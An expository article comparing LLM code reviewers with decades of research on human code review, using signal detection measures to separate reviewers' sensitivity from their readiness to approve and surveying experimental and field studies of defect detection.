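# Do LLM code reviewers approve too readily? The evidence set beside decades of research on human code review

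## Code review and how to measure a bias toward approval

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change to a program, usually before the change joins the team's shared codebase. Reviewers look for mistakes and check that colleagues will be able to understand and maintain the code. Until recently the reviewers were people, with some help from automated tools. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that generate text and code, now do much of this work, often on code that LLMs wrote. Since September 2026, GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, has let administrators count an approval from its AI assistant Copilot toward the approvals a change needs (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

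A reviewer may approve too much code because it cannot tell faulty code from sound code, or because it can tell them apart fairly well but objects too rarely. These problems need different fixes, and counting approvals is not enough to distinguish them.

### One change on its way to a merge

Developers keep a codebase in a repository, a store that also records its past versions. To alter the code, an author submits a change, which GitHub calls a pull request: a set of edits with a title and a description. The platform displays the edits as a diff, a listing of the lines that the change adds, removes or alters. Imagine an online shop whose code looks up a customer's discount, and a developer who submits this diff, where a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign an added one:

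```diff
 def discount_for(code):
     if code in DISCOUNTS:
         return DISCOUNTS[code]
-    return 0
+    return None
```

The developer explains in the description that the shop can now distinguish a wrong discount code from one worth nothing. The reason is sensible and the diff matches it. But an unchanged file calculates the bill as `price - discount_for(code)`, and subtracting `None` from a number causes an error in Python. The checkout will now crash whenever a customer mistypes a code. The automated tests pass because none of them covers mistyped codes.

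A reviewer reads the diff and can attach comments to particular lines. A comment that reports a problem is called a finding. The reviewer then submits a verdict, for which GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists three options: "comment" leaves feedback without a decision, "approve" signals that the change is ready to merge, and "request changes" flags feedback that the author should address first. A reviewer who searches for every use of the function will find the subtraction and request changes. The author then fixes the billing code and submits a new version for review. If the reviewer reads only the five lines above, they will probably approve. The author merges the change into the main codebase, and the shop learns of the fault from its customers. An escaped bug is a defect like this one, which passes review and is discovered after the merge.

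Approving the discount change is a false acceptance. The opposite error, a false rejection, is rejecting or flagging a sound change, which wastes the author's time and damages the reviewer's credibility. Many projects add a merge gate, a rule that blocks merging until stated conditions hold. At Google, where nearly every change goes through review, one colleague must mark the change "looks good to me". An owner of that part of the codebase and someone qualified in the house style for the programming language must also approve it, though one person often fills all these roles.

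### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Code review began as a much heavier procedure than it is today. Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) describes how IBM did it. A team of about four (a moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester) studied the material separately, then met for no more than two hours at a time while one of them paraphrased the program aloud and the others looked for errors. The moderator checked every repair afterwards, and if the repairs touched more than five percent of the material, the team inspected all of it again. Fagan credited the method with finding most of a program's errors early, and believed that the meeting found far more than the solitary preparation did. In the 1990s Votta found instead that inspectors spotted most defects while preparing alone, according to the history of code review in *Rethinking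 Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026). Contributors to open-source projects such as Linux and Apache lived too far apart to meet, so they posted changes to mailing lists, and whoever had the time and knowledge replied. Google built a web tool for review in 2006, GitHub popularised the pull request from 2008, and automated builds and tests took over some of the routine checking. Today a few people read a diff at their own desks, usually within hours or a day.

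### What an LLM reviewer receives and returns

An automated review starts with a prompt. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot products, the software combines the diff with context such as the pull request's title and body, and with any instructions that the project has written for its reviewer. The model therefore reads the author's own account of the change along with the code. It returns comments tied to specific lines of specific files, sometimes with replacement code that the author can apply in a couple of clicks. GitHub also documents that Copilot takes the project's instructions from the branch that holds the proposed edits, so a pull request can change the instructions for its own review.

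A reviewer given only such a prompt could not be sure of the fault in the discount change, because the subtraction is in a file outside the diff. A review agent, which is an LLM with access to tools, can search for that file. The model requests a search or a file, and the software returns the result. After each result, the model either makes another request or writes its report. Copilot's reviewer moved to this design in March 2026, and GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026) lists related code, directory structure and references among the things it can gather. In the shop example, an agent could search for `discount_for`, open the billing file and find the subtraction. With permission to run programs, it could also try a checkout with a wrong discount code.

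Review agents seldom execute code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,000 past changes from open-source projects to review. Each agent received the title, the description, the diff and a snapshot of the repository, with no hint that the change contained a bug, and listed its findings in order of severity. The agents spent most of their turns reading and searching. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model in the comparison, executed code in 9.7% of its turns, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. The median review lasted 35 turns for Opus 5 and 17 for Sol.

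Some products divide code review into separate tasks. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for a service built on its Claude models, describes several agents that examine a change in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A further step checks their findings against the code's behaviour and filters out mistaken ones. The service then removes duplicates and posts each remaining finding as "important", a "nit" (a minor issue) or a bug that existed before the change. The filter spares authors false alarms but can also discard real bugs.

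### Findings, silence and approval

A list of findings does not determine whether a change should merge. Google's *Speed of Code Reviews* says that in certain situations human reviewers should approve a change while their own comments on it are unresolved. Anthropic's service can report an important bug without blocking the merge, because its status check always ends as "neutral". A project that wants to block such merges has to write its own rule based on the counts of findings.

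A review without findings is harder to interpret, because it doesn't always mean that the reviewer examined everything and saw no problem. Copilot skips some file types, including dependency lists such as `package.json`, so it won't comment on a faulty edit there. Anthropic lets a project name files and kinds of problem on which its reviewer should post nothing. When a run of Anthropic's reviewer fails or exceeds its time limit, it posts no findings and, again, blocks nothing. The status check's title records the error, but anyone who counts only comments will mistake the failed run for a clean review.

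Approval is a formal act that affects whether a change can be merged. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, which can be confused with an approval but by default does not count toward the merge requirement. Copilot can submit an approval that satisfies the requirement only if administrators have enabled approvals.

Researchers have to decide which of these outputs count as accepting a change, and their decision can change the result. If any comment counts as an objection, a reviewer that attaches a naming suggestion to every change will appear to reject everything. Counting silence as approval will make a reviewer look more lenient than it is when some of its runs crash.

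### Why a high approval rate proves little

Reviewers approve most changes in many projects, but a high approval rate alone does not show that they approve too readily. If 95% of changes are sound, a perfect reviewer approves 95% of all changes. A reviewer who rejects a random 5% of changes without opening the diff has the same approval rate, but on average lets through 95% of the faulty changes. The approval rate depends on how many changes are faulty, how often the reviewer flags those, and how often the reviewer flags sound ones, so these three quantities cannot be worked out from the approval rate alone.

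Some readiness to approve is also deliberate policy. The software developer Willison (2019) quotes Google's review standard, under which reviewers "should favor approving" a change once it definitely improves the overall health of the code, even if it is imperfect. An approval bias, by contrast, is a tendency to approve beyond what is explained by the quality of the changes and the reviewer's ability to tell good changes from bad ones.

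### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists met the same problem when they studied how people detect faint signals. A listener who reports many tones may have sharp hearing or may just say "yes" a lot. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists medical diagnosis, jury decisions and industrial inspection among its uses. In code review, the signal is a fault. The theory assumes that each change makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Suspicion follows one bell curve for sound changes and another, higher on the scale, for faulty ones. The reviewer flags a change when suspicion passes a threshold.

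Let H be the share of faulty changes that the reviewer flags, and F the share of sound changes that the reviewer flags. The false-acceptance rate is then 1 − H, and the false-rejection rate is F. Let z be the inverse normal function, which converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.20) is about −0.84. The two measures are

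d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Sensitivity, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. It is 0 for a reviewer who cannot tell faulty changes from sound ones, and increases as the curves move apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point where the curves cross. At c = 0, the reviewer errs at the same rate on faulty and sound changes. A positive c indicates a bias toward approval, and a negative c indicates a bias toward objecting.

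Take two reviewers and 100 changes, of which 10 are faulty:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| H, flag rate on faulty changes | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| F, flag rate on sound changes | 0.20 | 0.046 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Criterion c | 0 | 0.84 |
| Faulty changes passed (of 10) | 2 | 5 |
| Sound changes flagged (of 90) | 18 | about 4 |
| Changes approved (of 100) | 74 | about 91 |

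A and B discriminate equally well, yet B lets through more than twice as many faults. B still makes fewer mistakes in total, about 9 against 20, so a ranking by accuracy would put B first. Which reviewer a team should prefer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A's stricter threshold prevents three false acceptances but adds about fourteen false rejections, so A is the better choice when a false acceptance does more than about 4.6 times as much harm as a false rejection. A crash at the checkout very likely does that much harm, though a typing error in a help page may not. Fagan estimated that errors cost 10 to 100 times as much to correct late in development as early, which suggests that a false acceptance can easily exceed this ratio.

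The right remedy also depends on whether the problem lies in the reviewer's criterion or its sensitivity. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov note that the usual cause is a change in the inspectors' criterion, so remedies for declining sensitivity would not help. Instructions can also shift the criterion. For example, a judge's definition of reasonable doubt affects how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell the guilty from the innocent. Similarly, a team whose LLM reviewer resembles B might gain more from a new prompt than from a more capable model.

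*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to LLMs that checked other LLMs' restaurant recommendations rather than code. Five models accepted or rejected recommendations that either met all of a customer's requirements or broke exactly one, and they were always shown the evidence of the breach. The researchers varied the account of how the recommending assistant had checked its own work. In the version where the evidence excerpts did not identify their restaurant, accuracy fell from 0.80 with no such account to 0.70 with a detailed one, because the models rejected more of the correct recommendations (60%, up from 39%). They rejected 99 to 100% of the faulty ones throughout. The criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.59, further toward rejection, while d′ showed no decline. Catch rates so close to 100% make d′ imprecise, but the rise in false rejections does not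 depend on it.

These measures separate sensitivity from readiness to object only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov regard equal width as the more doubtful assumption. Researchers can test it with graded ratings, in which each grade acts as a separate threshold, but not with yes-or-no verdicts. The severity labels that LLM reviewers attach to findings might serve as graded ratings. When a reviewer flags all or none of the changes of one kind, z is infinite, so researchers commonly add half a case to each cell of the tally before they compute the rates. In a small sample, that adjustment can noticeably shift the result.

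### Why a test needs sound changes

Both formulas need F, which can be measured only on sound changes. A test made up entirely of faulty changes yields only H. An H of 0.50 could come from reviewer B, who rarely flags a sound change, or from a reviewer who flags half of all changes at random, for whom F is also 0.50 and both d′ and c are 0. Such a test can measure recall, the share of known defects that a reviewer reports, but it cannot show an approval bias.

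The benchmark that Yang and colleagues built is of this kind, since every change in it contains a known bug. Its scoring is stricter than a count of flags because a finding earns credit only if it matches the known bug, so indiscriminate complaints would gain little. Listing more findings still helps. Claude Opus 5 named 48% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge when the researchers counted only its top finding, and 86% when they counted its top ten. These tasks cannot measure how many of the additional findings would have been false alarms on sound code.

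A study can measure both kinds of error if it includes correct programs as controls. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) did this and found that six LLM reviewers wrongly rejected 10.6% of correct programs and wrongly accepted 1.0% of faulty ones. Controls matter most when the set-up changes. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), a prompt that also asked for an explanation cut GPT-4o's false acceptances on one set of small programs from 19 to 0 but raised its false rejections from 184 to 451. A test with only faulty programs would have missed the rise in false rejections.

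A test with controls still measures the criterion only under its own conditions. Chen and colleagues told their models that the assistant was sometimes wrong, while Yang and colleagues did not warn their agents of a bug. A reviewer who expects faults may flag more changes, whether or not they are faulty, so rates from a test in which half the changes are faulty may not hold in a project where few are.

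Good controls are hard to find because nothing in a project's history proves that a change contained no bugs, whereas a later repair can prove that it contained one. Researchers can audit their controls by hand or use small programs whose correct behaviour they can test thoroughly. They also have to decide which objections are legitimate. Fagan counted as an error anything that causes a malfunction or keeps a program from meeting its specification. Google gives more weight to whether other engineers will understand the code over time. By that standard, a reviewer may be right to hold up a change that works perfectly, but a test of correctness alone would record the decision as a false rejection.

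## Experiments on how many known defects human reviewers find

Researchers measure human recall by giving people unfamiliar code with known defects and counting how many each person reports. The average is often close to half of the defects, but detection rates vary widely between people and between defects.

### The average reader finds about half

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) compared reading a program with running it. The participants were 32 professional programmers at NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation and 42 advanced students. The four test programs had 145 to 365 lines each and 34 faults in total. The programs' original developers had made most of the faults, and the researchers planted the rest. Each participant worked on three programs, using code reading on one and a different form of testing on each of the other two.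 Code readers had the source code and a specification but could not run anything. They worked out what each small piece of the program did, combined the pieces into a description of the whole, and looked for places where that description differed from the specification.

On average, participants found 50% of a program's faults, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points and a range from 0% to 100%. They found 54% by reading code, 55% with tests based on the specification, and 41% with tests that aimed to execute every statement. The professionals did best when reading, finding 16 percentage points more of the faults than by testing, which puts their reading average at roughly 60%. Years of experience correlated only weakly with the number of faults found (0.22).

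After each session, the professionals also estimated what share of the faults they had found. On average they estimated 75%, but they had found only 50%. Code readers were better judges than testers, in that readers who had found more faults also gave higher estimates. Still, this overconfidence could lead a careful reviewer to approve faulty code without meaning to be lenient.

In a much later experiment, reviewers found an ordinary bug at a similar rate. For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues recruited 146 people online, most of them working developers, to review a Java change of about 140 lines. The researchers had planted a bug in the handling of an unusual case, partly to check that participants took the task seriously. Seventy-six participants (52%) found it.

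Fagan reported a much higher figure, 82%, for a program at the insurer Aetna. Groups of three to five people inspected its design and then its code, and found 38 errors per thousand statements. Unit testing found eight more, and acceptance testing and six months of use found none, so the inspections had found 38 of 46. Any errors that nobody noticed would make the true rate lower. The 82% also combines two group inspections. In a systems programming project, the two together found about two thirds of the errors reported during development, and Fagan noted that each found less on its own.

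### Reading speed and the amount of code

Checking a function takes longer than grasping its purpose, because the reviewer has to work out what happens to particular values at each step. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) studied the effect of review speed in two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. The programs came from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers review their own work and log their time and defects. Slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects, even after the researchers allowed for differences in the developers' ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers found more than half of the defects in their code reviews and nearly two thirds in their design reviews. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which also used data from these courses,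 gives 53% for design reviews.

The developers chose their own pace, so part of the relationship between speed and defects found may arise because stopping to record defects slowed them down. They were also checking their own work, which is a different task from reviewing someone else's. No single speed limit suits all code, either. Fagan recommended about 150 lines an hour for inspection meetings on systems software, but the Aetna teams covered 539 statements an hour in their code inspection and still reached the 82% figure.

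Larger programs may also lower recall. Basili and Selby's professionals found about 75% of the faults in a 147-line set of list-handling routines, but only 28% in a 365-line program that maintained a database, although they spent longer on it. The programs contained different faults, so size may not fully explain the gap. Reviewers at Cisco also found fewer defects per line when a change exceeded 200 to 400 lines, according to the trade site CM Crossroads. But nobody knew how many defects those changes contained, and the data came from a review tool whose vendor had an interest in the result.

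### Defects that depend on code elsewhere

In the discount example, a reviewer could not recognise the fault without opening the billing file. Dunsmore, Roper and Wood, in *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, called such defects "delocalised" because the information needed to recognise them is spread through the software. They had 47 third-year computer science students inspect Java code containing 20 defects. The students found about 65% of the defects on average. All of them found the two easiest defects and none found the two hardest. The delocalised defects tended to be among the harder ones to find.

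Java encourages this scattering because programmers divide work among many small methods and let one class inherit behaviour from another. One method in the experiment only checked whether an email address belonged to a registered user. To verify it, a reader had to know what type of object one method returned, what a second method did with that object, and whether a third was defined locally or inherited.

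The team then tried to design a better way of reading. In a second experiment, with 64 students, some participants started with the classes that depended least on others and wrote a short description of each method, which they could consult when they later met a call to it. These structured readers did not find significantly more defects than students who read as they liked. As a group, however, they found every defect, while the other group missed some. Delocalised defects were again harder to find.

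A third experiment divided 69 students equally among three methods and gave them code with 14 defects, eight of them delocalised. Students with a checklist found 52% of the defects on average, those who wrote descriptions 44%, and those who traced typical uses of the program through the code 41%. The differences between the methods were not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.088). Individual students found between 2 and 11 defects, and there was one that none of them found.

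Reading can still find more interface faults than testing. These are faults in which one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another. Basili and Selby's code readers found nearly half of them, while the two kinds of testing found 31% and 25%. The readers had the whole program in front of them and a method that made them connect its parts, whereas a reviewer of a pull request has to decide which other files to open.

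### What reviewers are looking for

Participants in Braz, Fregnan and colleagues' experiment also reviewed code containing one of two security flaws, both caused by a failure to check a user's input. Eighty people received a change that pasted the input straight into a database query, so an attacker could add commands to the query. This attack, SQL injection, appears in textbooks, and 52 of the 80 (65%) found the flaw. The other 66 people received code that multiplied a price by the number of vacation days an employee wanted to buy, without ruling out negative numbers, so an employee who ordered minus five days would receive money instead of paying it. Only 14 (21%) noticed. Both flaws were visible in the code shown, and similar input checks would fix them, so the large difference suggests that many people were recognising a familiar pattern and not asking what an attacker might enter.

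The researchers then told participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and invited them to look again. Of the 80 people across both groups who had missed their vulnerability the first time, 60 still did not find it.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of instructions given before the review. They randomly assigned 150 people to four groups, and everyone reviewed the same 160-line Java change for registering users. The change wrote sensitive account data to an error log and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break.

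| Instructions | Participants | Found the log leak | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist fitted to the change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Telling reviewers to look for vulnerabilities made a very large difference, but adding a checklist brought no significant further improvement, even though both checklists included items that pointed to the flaws. In the group without security instructions, people who missed the log leak most often said they had focused on other things, such as the structure of the code, while those who missed the use of MD5 most often cited a lack of knowledge or experience. An instruction can redirect attention but cannot supply missing knowledge, which may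 be why many people in the instructed groups still overlooked the flaws. The results also complicate comparisons between people and LLMs, because a reviewer told to look for vulnerabilities has a considerable advantage over one simply asked to review a change.

Other experiments suggest that instructions work better when they give reviewers a specific task. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, had 48 graduate students search for faults in requirements documents, which state what a program must do. Students with a general checklist did no better than those without one. A third group followed "scenarios", procedures for finding a particular class of fault. This group found more faults overall and was no worse than the others at finding faults outside its assigned class. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For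 Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with 18 professionals and found the same pattern. Neither experiment used code, so the benefit may not fully apply to code review.

### What a second reader adds

If each of two readers finds half of the defects, and chance alone determines which ones, together they should find 75%. The real gain from a second reader is smaller because some defects are hard for everyone. Let p be the share of readers who find a given defect. Two randomly chosen readers working separately will both miss it with probability (1 − p)², so the pair's expected recall is the average of 1 − (1 − p)² over all the defects.

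For the 20 discovery rates in Dunsmore and colleagues' first experiment, this formula gives a recall of 65% for one reader and about 79% for two. If the defects had all been equally hard to find, two readers would have reached 87%. More readers of the same kind could not raise recall above 90%, because every reader missed the same two of the 20 defects. To find those two, a team would need a reader with different knowledge or a different method, such as running the program.

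The calculation assumes that someone combines both readers' findings without losing any, which meetings do not guarantee. Porter and colleagues found that meetings produced no net improvement, because the new faults teams found together were offset by faults that individuals had found but the team failed to record. A larger team may also bring little benefit in practice. When researchers drew inspectors at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers, neither team size (one, two or four people) nor the use of a second team significantly affected defect detection, though some combinations made inspections take much longer.

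### How far the results apply to everyday review

Human reviewers' recall is not fixed at 50%, because it depends on the mix of easy and hard defects. The researchers influenced that mix when they chose the programs and planted faults. In Basili and Selby's experiment, the professionals' recall ranged from 28% to 75% across programs.

The conditions also differed from those of an ordinary pull request. Basili and Selby's professionals spent an average of 2.75 hours on each program, and the students in Dunsmore and colleagues' third experiment spent about 77 minutes on theirs. Both groups received training beforehand. Few teams now train reviewers this way or prescribe a method of reading, so these conditions probably raised recall above what a quick review would achieve. But the participants were new to the code and lacked a regular reviewer's experience with the project.

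The online experiments were closer to current practice, since participants reviewed a diff on a screen without a meeting, but they were free to leave. In the 2021 experiment, 146 of the 472 people who opened the first page provided usable results, and in 2022, 150 of 522 did. Those who finished were probably more diligent or more interested than those who left.

The use of students seems to be a smaller problem. Basili and Selby's two student groups found 55% and 40% of the faults, compared with 50% for the professionals, though the groups did not all test the same programs.

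### False alarms and the missing sound code

A few of the experiments also counted false alarms. In the third Java experiment, each student reported about six real defects and three false alarms, so about a third of the reports were wrong. Individual totals ranged from 0 to 12, and the three reading methods did not differ significantly. Basili and Selby measured the faults found and the time spent, but not false alarms.

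An experiment on security review also recorded false alarms. Researchers hired 30 developers to examine a small web application by hand. It had seven known vulnerabilities, and none of the developers found all of them. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. This pattern would appear if the developers differed mainly in how sure they had to be before reporting a vulnerability, but it would also appear if some of them worked longer and wrote more.

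Because every program was faulty, these counts still do not give F, and c and d′ cannot be calculated for these reviewers without it. Even a reviewer whose only objection was a false alarm would have been right to withhold approval. The researchers also scored the problems that reviewers listed, not a decision about whether to merge.

This gap leaves two possible explanations for why the security instruction raised detection of the log leak from 3% to 46%. The instruction may have increased reviewers' sensitivity by drawing their attention to the relevant lines. It may also have lowered their threshold for reporting, so that they raised suspicions they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The participants' comments favour the first explanation, since many who had missed the leak said they were looking for other things. A firmer test would give the same instruction to reviewers of a change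 without vulnerabilities and count how many objected to the change.

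## What company and open-source records show about human review

Companies and open-source projects keep the comments, revisions and approvals from everyday code reviews. Researchers have used these records to study what reviewers object to and whether well-reviewed code fails less often. Unlike in the experiments, reviewers often know the project and the author, and nobody has planted defects in the code. The records cover far more code than the experiments did, but nobody knows how many defects that code contained.

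### Most findings concern maintainability

Developers at Microsoft most often named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, but most of their comments were about something else. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, watched and interviewed 17 employees who reviewed code, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and classified 570 comments from 200 randomly chosen discussion threads. Finding defects was the top motivation for 44% of both programmers and managers. Yet only 78 comments (14%) were about defects, and most of those pointed out small slips in logic, such as an unusual case the author had forgotten. The largest group (29%) suggested improvements unrelated to correctness, such as making code clearer or removing unused lines. Questions and answers about the purpose of a change came second.

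*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified the findings from nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and 23 reviews by students. A defect counted as functional if it could make the system fail when the code runs, and as an "evolvability" defect if it made the code harder to understand or modify, more error-prone, or less compliant with standards. At the company, about 20% of the findings were functional, more than 70% concerned evolvability, and the rest were false alarms. The researchers classified doubtful cases as functional, so their method did not lower the functional share. But the programmers had tested their code before the review, which must have removed some of the functional defects.

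In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) classified the edits that authors made between submitting a change and getting it accepted. They studied edits because a comment may lead to no repair, and an author may repair something that nobody mentioned. They considered more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review their code, and found only two that reviewed every change, ConQAT (a toolkit for monitoring software quality) and GROMACS (a program that simulates the motion of molecules). About three quarters of the edits improved maintainability, and one quarter changed what the program did.

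Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, who worked on engineering tools at Microsoft, give a similar figure for the company in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015). They report that about 15% of comments indicate a possible defect and at least 50% are about maintainability, but their two-page paper does not give the number of comments.

| Source | What the researchers classified | Number | Share about defects or the program's behaviour |
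|---|---|---|---|
| Bacchelli and Bird | Comments at Microsoft | 570 | 14% |
| Czerwonka and colleagues | Comments at Microsoft | not given | about 15% |
| Mäntylä and Lassenius | Findings in a company | 388 | about 20% |
| Mäntylä and Lassenius | Findings by students | 371 | 13% |
| Beller and colleagues | Edits in ConQAT, random sample | 892 | 19% |
| Beller and colleagues | Edits in ConQAT, latest tasks | 361 | about 25% |
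| Beller and colleagues | Edits in GROMACS | 216 | 31% |

### Why a low share of bug comments is not a low detection rate

Czerwonka and colleagues gave their paper a provocative title, but in the text they claim only that reviews often do not find functional problems serious enough to block a change. That claim does not follow from the 15% share of bug comments. Suppose a reviewer leaves 20 comments on a change, and three of them identify bugs, a share of 15%. The reviewer's recall is 100% if the change contained three bugs and 25% if it contained twelve. If the reviewer had made only those three comments, the share would be 100%, but the reviewer would have caught no more bugs.

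The sampling at Microsoft may also have lowered the share of defect comments. Bacchelli and Bird drew only on threads with at least two comments, so they left out any bug that a reviewer reported in one comment and the code's author fixed without replying. They also counted every comment in a thread, including the author's replies, which gives more weight to topics that can take long discussion, such as how best to structure a class, than to a missed edge case that may need only one sentence.

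Comment counts also leave out bugs that authors notice themselves during a review. In the projects that Beller and colleagues studied, 10 to 22% of the edits were not prompted by a review comment. ConQAT's developers said that authors made nearly all of that project's uncommented edits on their own initiative. Such edits occurred only in tasks where a reviewer had also requested a change, so a request for one repair may prompt authors to reread the rest of their code.

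The blog Entropic Thoughts defends review with a different measure, the number of defects found per unit of time. It cites a rate of about one defect every ten minutes during the first hour of review each day, as long as the reviewer covers fewer than about 50 lines in that time. A team could use that rate to judge whether review is worth the reviewer's time, but it would still not know how many defects the reviewer had missed.

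Some reviewers probably neglect bugs and comment on easier things instead. Several of Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees complained of colleagues who look only for easy errors. One senior developer had seen "quite a few" reviews in which someone commented on formatting and missed problems with security or the data model. The comment counts cannot show how often this happens, because a reviewer who missed a security flaw leaves the same formatting comments as one who had no flaw to find.

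### Reviewers who know the code

Microsoft's reviewers said their main difficulty was understanding the change. In the survey, programmers rated finding defects as the review purpose that requires the most understanding, well ahead of suggesting code improvements. Of the 873 respondents, 91% said they take longer to review unfamiliar files, and 82% said reviewers who know the files give different feedback. Many described that feedback as deeper and more likely to identify subtle defects.

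Code authors' opinions of the comments they received fit this account. Czerwonka and colleagues report that authors found only 33% of comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the codebase. The figure rose to about 67% by the reviewer's third review of the same part, and by the fourth it matched the project's long-term average. *What makes a code review useful?*, from the research newsletter RDEL, summarises a study with a smaller gap, in which 74% of comments were useful if the reviewer had worked on the file before and 60% if not.

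An author's opinion is an imperfect measure, since an author can dismiss a correct bug report or welcome a trivial suggestion. Reviewers whom a team asks back may also have been better from the start. Still, the gain over three or four reviews is large and suggests that experiments using reviewers new to the code underestimate what a project's regular reviewers can find.

At Microsoft, the share of useful comments also declined noticeably once a change touched 20 or more files. The tool vendor's data from Cisco show a similar pattern for larger changes.

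### Later defects in reviewed and unreviewed code

If review keeps bugs out of a product, then well-reviewed parts should need fewer repairs after release. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, tested this on four releases of three open-source systems: Qt (an application framework), VTK (3D graphics) and ITK (image analysis). They treated each directory of code as a component and counted the defects that developers fixed in it during the six months after release. They then used regression to estimate how these counts varied with the share of a component's changes that had been reviewed, while holding constant other traits that tend to accompany bugs, such as the component's size, earlier defects and number of occasional contributors.

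Components with a larger share of reviewed changes had significantly fewer later defects in two of the four releases, Qt 5.0.0 and VTK. A simpler comparison, without any allowance for other traits, is possible from the counts in their paper:

| Release | Fully reviewed components with later defects | Other components with later defects |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
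| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

McIntosh and colleagues also tested whether fully reviewed components had fewer defects, and found a significant difference only in Qt 5.1.0, one of the releases where the regression showed no significant effect. In ITK, fully reviewed components were defective more often. The apparent benefit of review coverage therefore depends heavily on the release and the statistical method.

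The researchers then measured review effort in fully reviewed components only, leaving out VTK because it had too few. They calculated the share of changes that only the author had approved, the share approved faster than 200 lines an hour, and the share approved without a comment from another team member. In all three remaining releases, components with a larger share of undiscussed changes had more later defects. Approval by the author alone was significantly linked to defects only in Qt 5.0.0, and fast approval only in Qt 5.1.0.

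The study estimates that lax participation is associated with up to five additional defects in a component, based on Qt 5.0.0 components in which authors alone approved at least 84% of the changes. The researchers rounded every positive prediction up to the next whole number, so a predicted "one defect" could be only slightly more than zero. The direction of these results is therefore more reliable than their size. A longer version of the study, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), added reviewers' expertise to the analysis and found that it also had a significant link with software quality.

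Other open-source studies also link review to fewer problems. In *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two*, Bavota and Russo (2015) studied three large systems. Unreviewed code in those systems was twice as likely as reviewed code to introduce defects, according to a later summary by researchers at Sony Mobile and several universities. Thompson and Wagner examined 3,126 GitHub projects and linked high review coverage and participation to fewer later issues and security bugs, according to Doğan's summary.

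The pattern did not hold when researchers at Sony Mobile repeated McIntosh and colleagues' analysis on the company's smartphone software. *A Study of the Quality-Impacting Practices of Modern Code Review* (Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues, 2016) covered about 20,000 changes by roughly 1,000 authors. Neither the share of changes reviewed during the project, the length of the recorded discussion, nor the speed of approval helped explain which components had defects after release. Components had fewer defects if more of their code came from inside the company and if authors revised their changes more during review. They had more defects if authors more often tested their changes without a second tester.

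Interviews with 15 employees suggested why the recorded discussion contained so little information. Some teams held regular review meetings, where people could talk in Japanese and go through a change that affected several files. The review tool recorded none of this. Authors also revised many changes several times before anyone had commented. Two engineers said they reread their own code in the review tool because it looks different there than in their editor, which makes easy mistakes more noticeable. Approval speed was a poor measure of care because reviewers handle urgent fixes first, so a small change may wait a long time for a quick look. All 25 senior engineers who assessed this explanation agreed with it.

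### Approval without a comment

A common sign of lax human review is an approval with no comment. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün, 2024) examined pull requests from five large software projects and found that 64.7% went through review without a comment. An "LGTM smell", named after "looks good to me", is a superficial review. Graphite, a company that sells a review tool, reports that 49% of the merged pull requests in its own data had an approval and no comments. In the latest ConQAT tasks and in GROMACS, more than half of the tasks passed review without any edits.

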